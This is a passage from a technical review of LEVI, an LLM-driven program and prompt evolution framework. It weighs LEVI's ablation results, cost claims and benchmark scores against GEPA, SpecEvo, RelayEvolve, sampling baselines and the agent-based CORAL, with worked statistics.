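- branches
- the depth of nested loops
- comprehensions, which are compact Python expressions for building lists

The simpler version used only code length and OpenEvolve's default measure of diversity. The simplification made no difference on transactions, where one kind of algorithm dominated anyway.

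On the spot problem, the average fell by 5 points with the simpler descriptor, but the t-statistic is only 2.3. One of the three runs with that descriptor scored 49.30, almost as high as the worst run of the complete system. The six features may make a bad run less likely, but three runs aren't enough to establish this.

Tanveer argues that the simpler descriptor let the archive shrink to fewer kinds of algorithm. To check this, Tanveer sorted the final spot programs into five families by their similarity and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, name each one:

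| Family (shortened names) | Complete | No seed phase | Simpler descriptor | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe fallback after losing a spot machine | 75 | 43 | 33 | 50.4 |
| Fallback that adapts to risk | 45 | 34 | 63 | 50.7 |
| Cautious about restart costs | 12 | 3 | 52 | 49.3 |
| Based on probabilities | 17 | 34 | 2 | 49.6 |
| Estimates restart costs | 1 | 14 | 0 | 42.2 |

The counts give little support to Tanveer's argument. The two largest families make up 80 percent of the programs in the complete version and 77 percent in the version with the simpler descriptor. The simpler descriptor changed which families dominated but hardly changed how concentrated the archive was.

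The best programs support Tanveer's view that the spot problem has several good solutions. Those from the three complete runs belong to three different families, and the best program found with the simpler descriptor belongs to a fourth.

Neither version's descriptor included results from running the programs, such as separate scores for tight and loose deadlines. Tanveer presents the combination of code features and behavior as one of LEVI's main advantages over OpenEvolve and GEPA, but this test covers only the code features.

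### Removing the larger model

Tanveer also tested how LEVI divides work between Qwen and Gemini 3 Flash by comparing three versions, each with a budget of $0.50 per run. The complete version used Gemini for a paradigm shift after every five evaluations. The Qwen-only version kept the same schedule but used Qwen for the paradigm shifts. The version without roles had no paradigm shifts and sent a random 10 percent of ordinary mutations to Gemini.

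| Problem | Version | Final scores of the three runs | Average | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Complete | 62.91, 67.89, 63.36 | 64.7 | – |
| Transactions | Qwen only | 65.63, 66.98, 69.47 | 67.4 | 1.4 |
| Transactions | No roles | 68.11, 69.02, 62.00 | 66.4 | 0.6 |
| Spot | Complete | 51.72, 51.59, 51.53 | 51.6 | – |
| Spot | Qwen only | 50.35, 49.62, 50.65 | 50.2 | 4.5 |
| Spot | No roles | 51.46, 51.72, 50.31 | 51.2 | 1.0 |
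| EPLB | Complete | 60.00, 65.54, 66.05 | 63.9 | – |
| EPLB | Qwen only | 57.16, 57.19, 57.22 | 57.2 | 3.4 |
| EPLB | No roles | 63.85, 60.39, 57.14 | 60.5 | 1.2 |

On transactions, LEVI did better on average without Gemini, but the difference is within the normal variation between runs. Tanveer thinks calls to Gemini waste money here because the problem needs many small improvements, not a new kind of algorithm. This is plausible because, if each call uses 5,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, $0.50 buys about 480 calls to Qwen, but only about 280 calls in total if one in ten goes to Gemini.

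On the spot problem, Gemini added only 1.4 points, but all three runs with it beat GEPA's published frontier-model score of 51.4, and none of the Qwen-only runs did. One 50-cent run also matched the 51.72 of LEVI's main $4.50 run, at a ninth of the cost and a sixtieth of the $30 budget that Tanveer lists for the rivals.

The three Qwen-only spot scores are identical to the complete version's scores in the seed test, which suggests that Tanveer used the same runs for both. This would make sense, because the seed test also used only Qwen. But the paper lists different random seeds and stopping rules for the two tests. For both descriptions to fit the same runs, 1,250 successful evaluations would have to cost at most $0.50, or 0.04 cents each, which is possible only if the prompts and programs were short.

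Gemini appears to matter most on EPLB. The three Qwen-only runs ended within 0.06 points of one another, and Tanveer found that they had all settled on greedy bin-packing. The runs with Gemini scored between 60 and 66. The t-statistic of 3.4 is below the strict threshold of 4.3 that applies here, but the effect is probably real, because every run with Gemini scored higher than all the Qwen-only runs.

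Tanveer credits this improvement to paradigm shifts, but Gemini normally writes the four seeds as well, so removing Gemini from LEVI entirely would also change the starting programs. The timing suggests that the seeds may have helped. LEVI passed the Qwen-only result after spending about $0.10, and the seed phase alone costs about $0.12 at the call sizes used above. Tanveer calls passing that result at $0.10 a fivefold cost advantage, but he is comparing it with the full $0.50 budget of runs that had stopped improving.

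The EPLB program that Tanveer printed also provides some evidence for paradigm shifts. A comment in it criticizes what "current solutions" do, which resembles a heading about "Current Best Solutions" in the paradigm-shift prompt. The prompt for seeds refers to "Existing Seeds" instead. The program therefore probably came from a paradigm shift, although its score of 60.0 was the lowest of the three complete runs. Testing a version that used Gemini only for the seeds would show how much each step contributes.

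### Using both models without roles

LEVI's division of labor has weaker support than its use of a larger model. On EPLB, the complete version averaged 63.86, and the version that chose between Qwen and Gemini at random averaged 60.46. Both sets of runs have a standard deviation of 3.36, so the calculation is:

t = (63.86 − 60.46) ÷ √(3.36²/3 + 3.36²/3) = 3.40 ÷ 2.74 = 1.24

If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 28 percent of the time. The version without roles did slightly better than the complete one on transactions and slightly worse on the spot problem, but neither difference is clear. If the true gap on EPLB is 3.4 points, Tanveer would need about 17 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting it. Those 34 runs would cost $17 at $0.50 each.

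Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret, because the version without roles also dropped the paradigm-shift prompt. A better test would keep this prompt but choose the model at random each time. *SpecEvo* (Hieu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a related control that picks a small or a large model with equal probability for every call.

Comparing the 50-cent runs with LEVI's main runs shows how much remains unexplained:

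| Problem | Qwen only, $0.50 | Qwen and Gemini, $0.50 | Main run | Best rival in the March post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 67.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| Spot | 50.2 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 51.4 |
| EPLB | 57.2 | 63.9 | 74.6 | 70.2 |

With Qwen alone and a budget of $0.50, LEVI's average didn't beat the best rival on any of the three problems. On EPLB, the main run scored almost 11 points more than the average $0.50 run with Gemini, but it had nine times the budget and also used MiMo for ordinary mutations. Tanveer didn't test MiMo's contribution separately, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the larger budget and how much from the extra model.

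### The missing sampling test

Tanveer compared LEVI with other complex frameworks and with versions of LEVI that had parts removed, but not with plain repeated sampling. For that test, Qwen would write 750 programs from the same task description, without seeing earlier ones, and only the best would be kept. If it scored close to 67.6 on transactions, LEVI's harness would be adding little.

A slightly less basic control would always ask the model to improve the best program so far. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, used this as their baseline and found that versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler searches, so beating OpenEvolve with a small model may be an easier test than it appears. They also ran the baseline 100 times per problem for each Qwen model they tested, because a few runs often aren't enough to tell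 a better method from a lucky one.

Two further tests would show whether LEVI's advantage comes from its seeds or its archive. Tanveer could extend the seed phase to 750 evaluations, so that Qwen kept writing new algorithms and variants without an archive, or start OpenEvolve from LEVI's seeds. The seeds would probably help OpenEvolve, since varied starting programs raised its LLM-SQL score in tests by Cheng and colleagues. If they removed most of the difference between the two frameworks' scores, users could get much of LEVI's benefit by adding a seed phase to a framework they already use.

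Cost is not a serious obstacle to any of these tests. At the call sizes used above, 750 calls to Qwen cost about 80 cents.

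## Improving prompts with fewer test runs

The experiments so far involve programs, which a computer can usually score in seconds. LEVI can also search for better prompts, but scoring them is the main expense.

Prompt optimization rewrites a language model's prompt without changing the model. Agrawal and colleagues give an example from a system that searches Wikipedia twice to answer a question. After the first search, a language model reads a summary of the results and writes the second query. Its starting prompt is a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA wrote a far longer prompt, with examples and an instruction to look for articles that the first search missed. In one example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should name the region.

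On HoVer, one of LEVI's test benchmarks, each rollout (a run of the system on one example) takes four model calls. If each call sends 2,000 tokens and receives 500, a rollout with the small model Qwen3-8B costs about 0.12 cents at the prices Tanveer lists. GEPA's 7,051 rollouts on HoVer would cost about $8.50, and LEVI's 2,870 about $3.40. With a model 50 times as expensive, LEVI would save about $250.

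### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA improves prompts through what its developers call reflection:

1. It runs a parent prompt on three training examples and records what the system did, along with written feedback, such as a list of the articles it failed to find.
2. A language model reads these records, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same three examples, GEPA runs it on the full validation set, which has 300 examples on most of the benchmarks.

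The written feedback is the main difference from a search that uses only scores. A score of zero shows that a query failed, while a list of missing articles also suggests how to fix the query.

GEPA chooses parents from the Pareto front, the prompts that do best on particular validation examples. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, this rule scored 6.4 points higher overall than always choosing the prompt with the best average. The simpler rule often got stuck after one improvement.

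Most of GEPA's rollouts go to the validation set. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several Wikipedia articles, GEPA found its best prompt after 6,438 rollouts, only 737 of them on training examples. The other 5,701 equal 19 passes through the 300 validation examples. Across the four benchmarks in LEVI's tests, validation took 88 to 92 percent of the rollouts. GEPA uses the validation rollouts only to compare prompts, and the model that rewrites the prompts never sees them. Agrawal and colleagues suggested a smaller or changing validation set as future work.

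LEVI rewrites prompts in much the same way. It shows the model examples of failures and tells it to include any lessons from them in the new prompt. It stores the results in its archive, as it does with programs. But it tests most new prompts on a proxy benchmark of 30 or 40 examples instead of the full set.

### Choosing the examples

The proxy benchmark has to rank prompts much as the full set would. To choose it, LEVI writes five varied prompts, called calibration prompts, and scores each one on every example. It then builds the subset one example at a time, always adding the example with the highest value:

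value = 0.5 × rank agreement + 0.5 × separation − 0.15 × redundancy

- **Rank agreement** is the share of pairs of calibration prompts that the subset, including the new example, puts in the same order as the full set. A pair that ties on only one of the two gets partial credit.
- **Separation** measures how much the prompts' scores differ on each example in the subset. It is the average standard deviation, rescaled.
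- **Redundancy** is the average correlation, ignoring the sign, between the new example's scores and those of each example already chosen.

Suppose there are four calibration prompts and four examples, and 1 means a pass:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

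The full set ranks the prompts A, B, C, D, which gives six pairs to check. Example 2 alone gets four pairs right and leaves A tied with B and C tied with D. If a tie earns half credit, its rank agreement is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Example 4 does worse because it puts C above B. With separation scaled so that an even split counts as 1, the first two picks work out like this:

| Pick | Example | Rank agreement | Separation | Redundancy | Value |
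|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| First | **2** | 0.83 | 1 | 0 | **0.92** |
| First | 3 | 0.83 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| First | 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Second | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Second | 3 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Second | **4** | 0.92 | 1 | 0 | **0.96** |

Examples 2 and 3 tie for the first pick, and the table shows the case where LEVI picks example 2. Example 3 is an exact copy of example 2, so LEVI picks example 4 second. Together, examples 2 and 4 put A first and D last, with B and C tied. A third pick would add example 3, which would break the tie and restore the full order.

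Five calibration prompts form only ten pairs, and a handful of examples may be enough to order all ten correctly. Rank agreement would then give little guidance on which other examples to include, so LEVI would choose most of its 30 or 40 examples for separation and low redundancy.

Selecting examples by separation can leave out hard ones on which a much better prompt could show its advantage. If all five calibration prompts fail an example, its separation is zero and LEVI will probably exclude it. GEPA's rule would keep a prompt that was the first to solve such an example, but LEVI might never run the prompt on it.

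Separation also can't distinguish useful examples from noisy ones, because random results can make an example seem to separate the prompts well. Agrawal and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with some randomness in its word choice, so the same prompt could pass an example once and fail it the next time.

### Cost and accuracy of the subset

Tanveer estimates the number of rollouts for a search that tests 50 prompts, with 150 examples in the full set, as:

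rollouts = 150 × calibration prompts + 50 × subset size

Running five calibration prompts on the full set takes 750 rollouts, and testing all 50 prompts on a subset of 35 examples takes another 1,750, for a total of 2,500. Testing all 50 on the full set would take 7,500. Ten calibration prompts would give 45 pairs instead of ten, but the same 2,500 rollouts would allow a subset of only 20 examples.

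To test the method, Tanveer scored 24 prompts on 150 problems from IFBench, a benchmark for following exact instructions. LEVI chose a subset using some of the prompts, and Tanveer checked how well the subset ranked the others. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The averages over 60 random splits, at a cost of 2,500 rollouts, were:

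| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| LEVI's subset, plain average | 0.61 |
| One typical example from each group of similar ones (k-medoids) | 0.31 |
| Random subset, with weights fitted by ridge regression | 0.04 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.61 means that the subset puts about 72 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is accurate enough to guide a search but not to pick the best prompt. Tanveer writes that LEVI returns to the full set for late-stage selection, which should catch some of the mistakes.

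LEVI's method did much better than the alternatives tested, but those alternatives were weak. Ridge regression had to fit 35 weights to five prompts, which is far too little data. Tanveer didn't test the obvious baseline, a plain average over a random subset.

A rough calculation suggests that a random subset would have done fairly well. Even if all the prompts were equally good and every result was pure chance, a prompt's average on 35 random examples would correlate with its average on all 150, because the 35 are part of the 150. The expected correlation is √(35 ÷ 150), or 0.48, and the rank correlation is only slightly lower. Without calibration, 2,500 rollouts would be enough for 50 random examples per prompt, which raises the expected correlation to √(50 ÷ 150), or 0.58. Real differences between the prompts would normally raise it further. LEVI's subset may still be better than a random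 one, but probably by much less than the table suggests.

### Results against GEPA

Tanveer tested LEVI on four benchmarks from the GEPA paper. Qwen3-8B both answered the examples and wrote the new prompts:

| Benchmark | Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | LEVI | GEPA rollouts | LEVI rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several articles | 42.33 | 62.33 | **63.00** | 6,871 | 2,750 |
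| IFBench | Follow exact instructions, such as using a word three times | 36.90 | 38.61 | **46.33** | 3,593 | 1,870 |
| HoVer | Find the articles needed to check a claim | 35.33 | **52.33** | 49.00 | 7,051 | 2,870 |
| PUPA | Use an outside model without revealing private details | 80.82 | **91.85** | 89.73 | 2,426 | 1,275 |
| **Average** | | 48.85 | 61.28 | **62.02** | 4,985 | 2,191 |

LEVI's average score is 0.74 points higher than GEPA's, with 44 percent of the rollouts. These results support the claim that LEVI finds prompts of similar quality with less than half the rollouts, but they don't show that it finds better ones. LEVI scored lower than GEPA on HoVer and PUPA, and it used slightly more than half of GEPA's rollouts on IFBench and PUPA. These results contradict Tanveer's claim in the abstract that LEVI matches or beats GEPA on all four benchmarks with less than half the rollouts.

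LEVI's lead depends entirely on IFBench. On the other three benchmarks, GEPA averages 68.8 and LEVI 67.2. Tanveer checked the subset method only on IFBench, so there is no direct evidence of how well the subsets rank prompts on the other three.

GEPA did unusually badly on IFBench. It found its best prompt there after 678 rollouts. About 600 of those were for validation, enough for only two passes through the validation set, one for the starting prompt and one for a revision. GEPA's final prompt was therefore probably the first revision it accepted, and the remaining 2,900 or so rollouts led to nothing better. On the other three benchmarks, GEPA found its best prompt near the end of its budget, so stopping it early would have lowered its score, which makes LEVI's savings on those three more convincing.

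However, Agrawal and colleagues set GEPA's budgets to match the number of rollouts used by MIPROv2, rather than to suit GEPA. MIPROv2 is an older optimizer that averages 55.11 on these benchmarks. A fairer test of efficiency would stop GEPA at LEVI's number of rollouts and compare the scores.

Tanveer reports one score per benchmark, with no repeated runs or error bars. The scores for GEPA, MIPROv2 and the starting prompts match those in the GEPA paper to two decimal places, so Tanveer apparently copied them instead of running the tests again. Any difference in how the two teams ran Qwen3-8B would then skew the comparison for or against LEVI.

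The gaps are small compared with chance variation. LEVI's lead on HotpotQA is two of the 300 test questions, and GEPA's lead on HoVer is ten of 300. If two equally good prompts each score about 50 percent on 300 independent questions, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Testing both prompts on the same questions reduces that variation somewhat.

The results also depend on luck in the search itself. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports that GEPA's test scores varied by several points between runs with different random seeds, on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The paper studies a version of GEPA that also merges pairs of prompts. Some settings of this version had seemed disastrous with Qwen3-8B, but they came within a few points of ordinary GEPA when rerun. In the original GEPA paper, the merging version scored 28.23 on IFBench, 10 points below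 ordinary GEPA, and 64.33 on HotpotQA, higher than LEVI's score.

*ESPO* (2026), a paper on another prompt optimizer, reports three runs per method and counts leads over GEPA of 0.8 points on HotpotQA and 1.3 on PUPA as ties. By that standard, LEVI and GEPA tie on HotpotQA. LEVI's 7.7-point lead on IFBench is more likely to be real, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

The comparison can't show how much the proxy benchmark contributes, because LEVI also differs from GEPA in its seeds and archive. Running LEVI with a random subset of the same size in place of the proxy benchmark would help separate these effects.

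Someone who already has a good prompt may gain less from GEPA than these scores suggest. When the ESPO team started from carefully written prompts, GEPA kept adding minor rules that made the prompts longer without improving accuracy. Tanveer didn't run a similar test of LEVI.

### Other ways to save rollouts

Several papers from 2026 describe other ways to reduce GEPA's test runs. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) keep the full validation set but run fewer prompts on it. Their method builds a pool of 100 prompts and tests each new one on only three examples. A prompt that beats its parent on those examples can become a parent itself without further testing. Once the pool is full, the method runs 20 prompts on the full set and keeps the best.

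They compared two ways of choosing the 20, at random or with a small neural network that predicts which prompts will score well and favors unusual ones. GEPA had 30 full validations. The averages over five benchmarks were:

| Method | Full validations | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | – | 41.38 | 19.41 |
| GEPA | 30 | 43.02 | 21.29 |
| Random choice | 20 | 45.15 | 21.96 |
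| Neural network | 20 | 45.68 | 22.80 |

With 300 validation examples, this reduces validation from 9,000 rollouts to 6,000, though building the pool takes extra compute. The saving is smaller than LEVI's, but Zhou and Cheng ran GEPA themselves on the same models. They repeated only the final test, not the search, so the small lead on Llama could be due to chance.

Random choice did almost as well as the neural network, which suggests that having a large pool mattered more than choosing cleverly from it. The same may be true of LEVI's subset. A user could also combine the two methods by ranking the whole pool on a proxy benchmark and running only the leading prompts on the full set.

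*Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) describes a version of GEPA that writes and tests several new prompts at once. On HoVer and a set of math problems, this made the search three to four times faster, and most settings matched or beat ordinary GEPA on the final test. One setting also reached strong validation scores with fewer evaluations and at lower cost. LEVI's savings are relative to the 2025 version of GEPA and may be smaller relative to the batched version.

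*AdaGEPA* (2026), which changes how GEPA chooses examples for feedback, measures such savings with a better design. It pairs runs by random seed and compares the two methods after the same number of rollouts.

A well-chosen subset doesn't help every optimizer. *p1* (2026) describes a method that selects a few training examples and uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write better prompts. On competition math problems, two selected examples were enough for clear gains. GEPA's scores on the same problems stayed close to the unoptimized score, even when it used those two examples for training or validation.

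## What other teams' experiments say about search design

Two outside teams have tested LEVI, both while presenting rival methods. In October 2026, Hieu and colleagues ran the complete program alongside four of the frameworks it is said to beat. In August, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relay, Don't Route*, tested what appears to be only LEVI's rule for dividing work between models. Nobody seems to have repeated Tanveer's own runs with the same models, settings and budgets.

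### LEVI in a rival's hands

Hieu and colleagues' method, SpecEvo, closely resembles LEVI. A frontier model writes five seeds, a small model writes 20 variants of each, and a 50-cell Voronoi archive holds the best program of each kind. The main differences are that SpecEvo redraws the cells after every 50 evaluations, picks parents by rank, and changes its request to the frontier model based on how long the search has been stuck.

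The team gave every framework three hours per run and averaged three runs. LEVI used Qwen3-30B-A3B for ordinary mutations and either GPT-5 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large open-weight model, for paradigm shifts. OpenEvolve, GEPA, AdaEvolve and EvoX used GPT-5 or Kimi for every call. The results on four of LEVI's seven problems were:

| Problem | Large model | LEVI | Four rivals | LEVI's rank | LEVI's cost | Rivals' cost |
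|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPLB | GPT-5 | 0.1446 | 0.1394–0.1462 | 3rd | $2.90 | $7.69–$10.04 |
| EPLB | Kimi | 0.1446 | 0.1287–0.1339 | 1st | $1.01 | $1.88–$2.25 |
| LLM-SQL | GPT-5 | 0.7228 | 0.6936–0.7287 | 3rd | $1.65 | $5.16–$6.44 |
| LLM-SQL | Kimi | 0.6654 | 0.6980–0.7043 | 5th | $0.51 | $1.55–$1.77 |
| Prism | GPT-5 | 26.256 | 26.235–26.256 | Tied 1st | $2.42 | $4.03–$6.38 |
| Prism | Kimi | 24.342 | 23.049–26.242 | 3rd | $0.62 | $1.69–$2.16 |
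| Transactions | GPT-5 | 3,777 | 3,828–4,078 | 5th | $1.20 | $2.38–$2.48 |
| Transactions | Kimi | 4,202 | 3,614–3,966 | 1st | $0.40 | $0.90–$1.15 |

With GPT-5, running LEVI once on each of the four problems cost $8.17 in total, and its rivals cost 2.7 to 2.9 times as much. So LEVI was clearly cheaper, though by less than the factor of 3.3 to 6.7 that Tanveer reports. These figures measure spending over three hours, not the cost of reaching a given score.

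The scores support a weaker claim than Tanveer's. LEVI was about as good as frameworks that used a large model throughout, but it didn't consistently beat them. It did better on a set of seven mathematical problems with GPT-5 as the large model, coming first or tying for first among the five frameworks on four of them. Running LEVI once on each of the seven problems cost about $17 in total, compared with about $57 for each rival.

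LEVI also fell short of its published scores. Its best runs in this test reached 0.1449 on EPLB, 0.7328 on LLM-SQL and 4,202 on transactions, while Tanveer reported 0.1523, 0.7985 and 4,464. Some of the gap comes from the difference in budgets, since Tanveer spent $12.50 on the transactions problem, about ten times what Hieu and colleagues spent with GPT-5. MiMo and the archive measurements that Tanveer chose for each problem may also have contributed.

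Rival frameworks also scored below their published results. AdaEvolve's best scores in this test were 0.7307 on LLM-SQL and 4,184 on transactions, compared with its published 0.7750 and 4,348. The three-hour limit or the computer may therefore have lowered several frameworks' scores.

Two details make the results harder to interpret. LEVI's average and best EPLB scores are the same with GPT-5 as with Kimi, so either the large model made no difference or the team used one set of runs twice. In a separate test limited to 500 model calls, 3.2 percent of LEVI's calls went to the large model. The default settings would send it roughly 8 percent, so LEVI may have had fewer paradigm shifts than it was designed for.

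Hieu and colleagues also found that 13 to 25 percent of LEVI's programs failed to run, compared with 5 to 8 percent for SpecEvo, which gives its small models regularly updated advice about past errors. The failure rate would have to be far higher than 25 percent for Qwen to lose its price advantage.

The team's results also bear on the claims that LEVI needs 12 or 15 times fewer evaluations. On 129 problems of fitting equations to scientific data, the team counted how many evaluations each framework needed to match the accuracy SpecEvo reached after 500 evaluations. LEVI needed 752, OpenEvolve 764 and AdaEvolve 715. Needing about as many as the other two while making most of its calls to a small model is a good result for LEVI, but it had no large advantage per evaluation.

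### The routing rule on its own

Luo and colleagues compared several ways of dividing a budget between a cheap model, Qwen-3.5-Flash, and a stronger one, Qwen-3.5-Plus. Every method used ShinkaEvolve's archive and the same mutation prompt. The row labeled "LEVI" therefore seems to lack LEVI's seeds and Voronoi archive and to keep only the rule that small edits go to the cheap model and structural changes to the stronger one. The averages of three runs at the largest budget were:

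| Method | Circles in a square | Circles in a rectangle | Transactions | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 2.321 | 2.265 | 3,874 | 26.244 |
| Strong model only | 2.445 | 2.347 | 3,722 | 26.104 |
| Random choice for each call | 2.456 | 2.357 | 3,818 | 26.202 |
| LEVI's routing rule | 2.414 | 2.257 | 3,697 | 25.563 |
| RelayEvolve | 2.536 | 2.362 | 3,943 | 26.248 |

On all four problems, LEVI's rule did worse than choosing a model at random. Three runs are too few to make most of the gaps clear. On transactions, for example, the difference between the rule and the cheap model alone has a t-statistic of only 1.3. But the result agrees with Tanveer's own test, in which dropping the roles made no clear difference.

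The complete LEVI program beat RelayEvolve on four of six mathematical problems in a 500-call test by Hieu and colleagues, who had no stake in which of the two won. RelayEvolve sent 89 percent of its calls to the large model. LEVI's seeds and archive probably contribute more to its performance than its routing rule does.

Luo and colleagues also provide some of the best outside evidence for Tanveer's view that most mutations don't need a strong model. They ran ShinkaEvolve on three problems, ten times each with a cheap model and ten times each with a strong one, and compared the progress made in the first 20 of 100 generations. The cheap model made 82 percent as much progress as the strong one on circle packing, 83 percent on Prism and 101 percent on transactions. The strong model's output cost six times as much per token.

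In the same runs, more than three-quarters of each run's total improvement came, on average, in the first 20 generations, whichever model wrote the programs. It is therefore not unusual for a search to come close to its best score within 50 evaluations. In Tanveer's spot-scheduling test, OpenEvolve's slow climb is more surprising than LEVI's early lead.

RelayEvolve uses its cheap and strong models in the opposite order from LEVI. The cheap model explores several separate lines of search, and once they stop adding useful programs, the strong model takes over a selection of them for the rest of the run. Reversing this order substantially lowered the score on packing circles in a square. LEVI starts with its stronger model, but only for four seeds, so this experiment doesn't show that LEVI's seeds are a mistake.

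### Sampling instead of searching

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether elaborate frameworks beat two plain sampling methods. Independent sampling sends a model the same request many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, adds a few of the working ones to the next request, and repeats. It picks those few at random, without favoring high-scoring programs.

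The team compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Sampling was also easier to run in parallel and took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Risi works at Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, so the comparison doesn't come from a competitor.

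The comparison is limited because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem and some differences were tiny. ShinkaEvolve also spread its calls over three Gemini 2.5 models, while the sampling methods used only the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, the result shows that a good score from a complex framework is weak evidence for the framework unless someone has tried sampling on the same problem.

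Gideoni and colleagues found that the setup around the search mattered more. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result and several hints, such as placing larger circles near the center. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a plain prompt. With so few runs, a split like this in the hints' favor would happen one time in five even if the hints made no difference.

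The evidence on problem formulation is stronger. In one problem, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to minimize a bound. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods reached 0.3482, a further drop about 20 times as large as the first.

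These findings apply to LEVI in two ways. Its seed phase is a form of sequential sampling, because each request includes earlier programs regardless of their scores. If that phase produces most of LEVI's lead, as the removal tests suggest, sampling might come close to LEVI's scores, but Tanveer never compared the two. Tanveer also tailored the archive measurements, and such preparation can make one framework look better than another.

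These experiments don't refute Tanveer's claims, though. They didn't include LEVI, their problems were mathematical, and they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much stronger than Qwen3-30B-A3B. A small model may depend more on LEVI's archive for variety.

Gupta and colleagues tested conditions closer to LEVI's because they used small models. They ran 30 harnesses on three mathematical problems using four open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, making more than 3.1 million model calls. After correcting for the number of harnesses tested, they found none that was significantly better, across the 12 combinations of model and problem, than their baseline of always trying to improve the best program so far.

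The most consistent harness differed from the baseline only in picking the parent at random from the whole history of programs 20 percent of the time. But the best harness varied from case to case, so the researchers tried splitting the budget among several. They started 12 runs with different harnesses, cut them to five, two and finally one as results came in, and scored 85.8 percent on average. Five full runs of the baseline on the same budget scored 84.4 percent.

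Changing the model made a much bigger difference. On the problem of placing points in a triangle, the baseline scored 56 percent with Qwen3-4B and 91 percent with GPT-OSS-20B, even though the larger model had only a fifth as many calls. Among models this small, no harness in the study made up for the weaker model. The result may not extend to LEVI's Qwen model, which is larger than either of the small Qwen models in the study.

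### Letting an agent run the search

In all the frameworks so far, fixed rules decide which program to change next and the model only writes the change. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves such decisions to a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run programs. The agent chooses which earlier attempts to study, tests its ideas privately and decides when a program is ready for scoring. It keeps notes and reusable tools in shared folders. CORAL prompts it to take notes and, after several attempts without improvement, to reconsider its approach.

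The team ran CORAL, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX with the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 problems. CORAL had or shared the best score on every one. It usually reached its final score within 5 to 20 evaluations, while the others typically took 60 to 100. LEVI wasn't part of the test, but five of the problems are in its main comparison:

| Problem | LEVI, published | Best fixed framework, Opus 4.6 | CORAL, Opus 4.6 | CORAL, MiniMax M2.5, one agent | CORAL, MiniMax M2.5, four agents |
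|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | **578.1** | 623.5 | 618.4 | 849.4 | 672.8 |
| EPLB | **0.1523** | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.129 |
| LLM-SQL | **0.7985** | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.693 | 0.730 |
| Prism | 26.26 | 26.26 | 26.26 | 25.85 | 26.26 |
| Transactions | 4,464 | 3,984 | **4,566** | 3,704 | 3,774 |

CORAL beat LEVI on transactions, with a schedule of about 219 time units to LEVI's 224. LEVI scored better on Cloudcast, EPLB and LLM-SQL, but running time affects the EPLB and LLM-SQL scores, and the teams used different computers.

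Qu and colleagues describe their results as averages of four runs, but every transaction score in their tables equals one million divided by a whole number, which would rarely be true of an average of different scores. These scores are probably from the best runs, like most of the published scores LEVI is compared with.

The evaluation counts also understate how much computation CORAL uses, because the main tables count only programs that the agent submitted for scoring. On the transactions problem, the agent tested 61 percent of its attempts privately before submitting them, and each attempt can involve many model calls. CORAL's 22 submissions therefore can't be compared with 22 of LEVI's candidates, and the main tables don't give costs in dollars.

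Making few submissions is still valuable when scoring is slow. If each evaluation took an hour and private tests were quick, CORAL could finish 22 evaluations in less than a day, while LEVI's usual $4.50 run would take almost four weeks.

CORAL's advantage may depend on a strong model. With MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, a single agent scored 3,704 on transactions and four agents working together scored 3,774. Both are below the 3,984 that EvoX reached with Opus 4.6. The team didn't run the fixed frameworks with MiniMax, so it's unclear whether an agent still does better with a weaker model.

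*SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly for removing structure. Its method keeps a single line of search. A model writes a new rule for solving a problem, receives the rule's score, running time and errors, and writes another. After every five attempts, the model summarizes what it has learned, and the summary and the best rule so far replace the older history.

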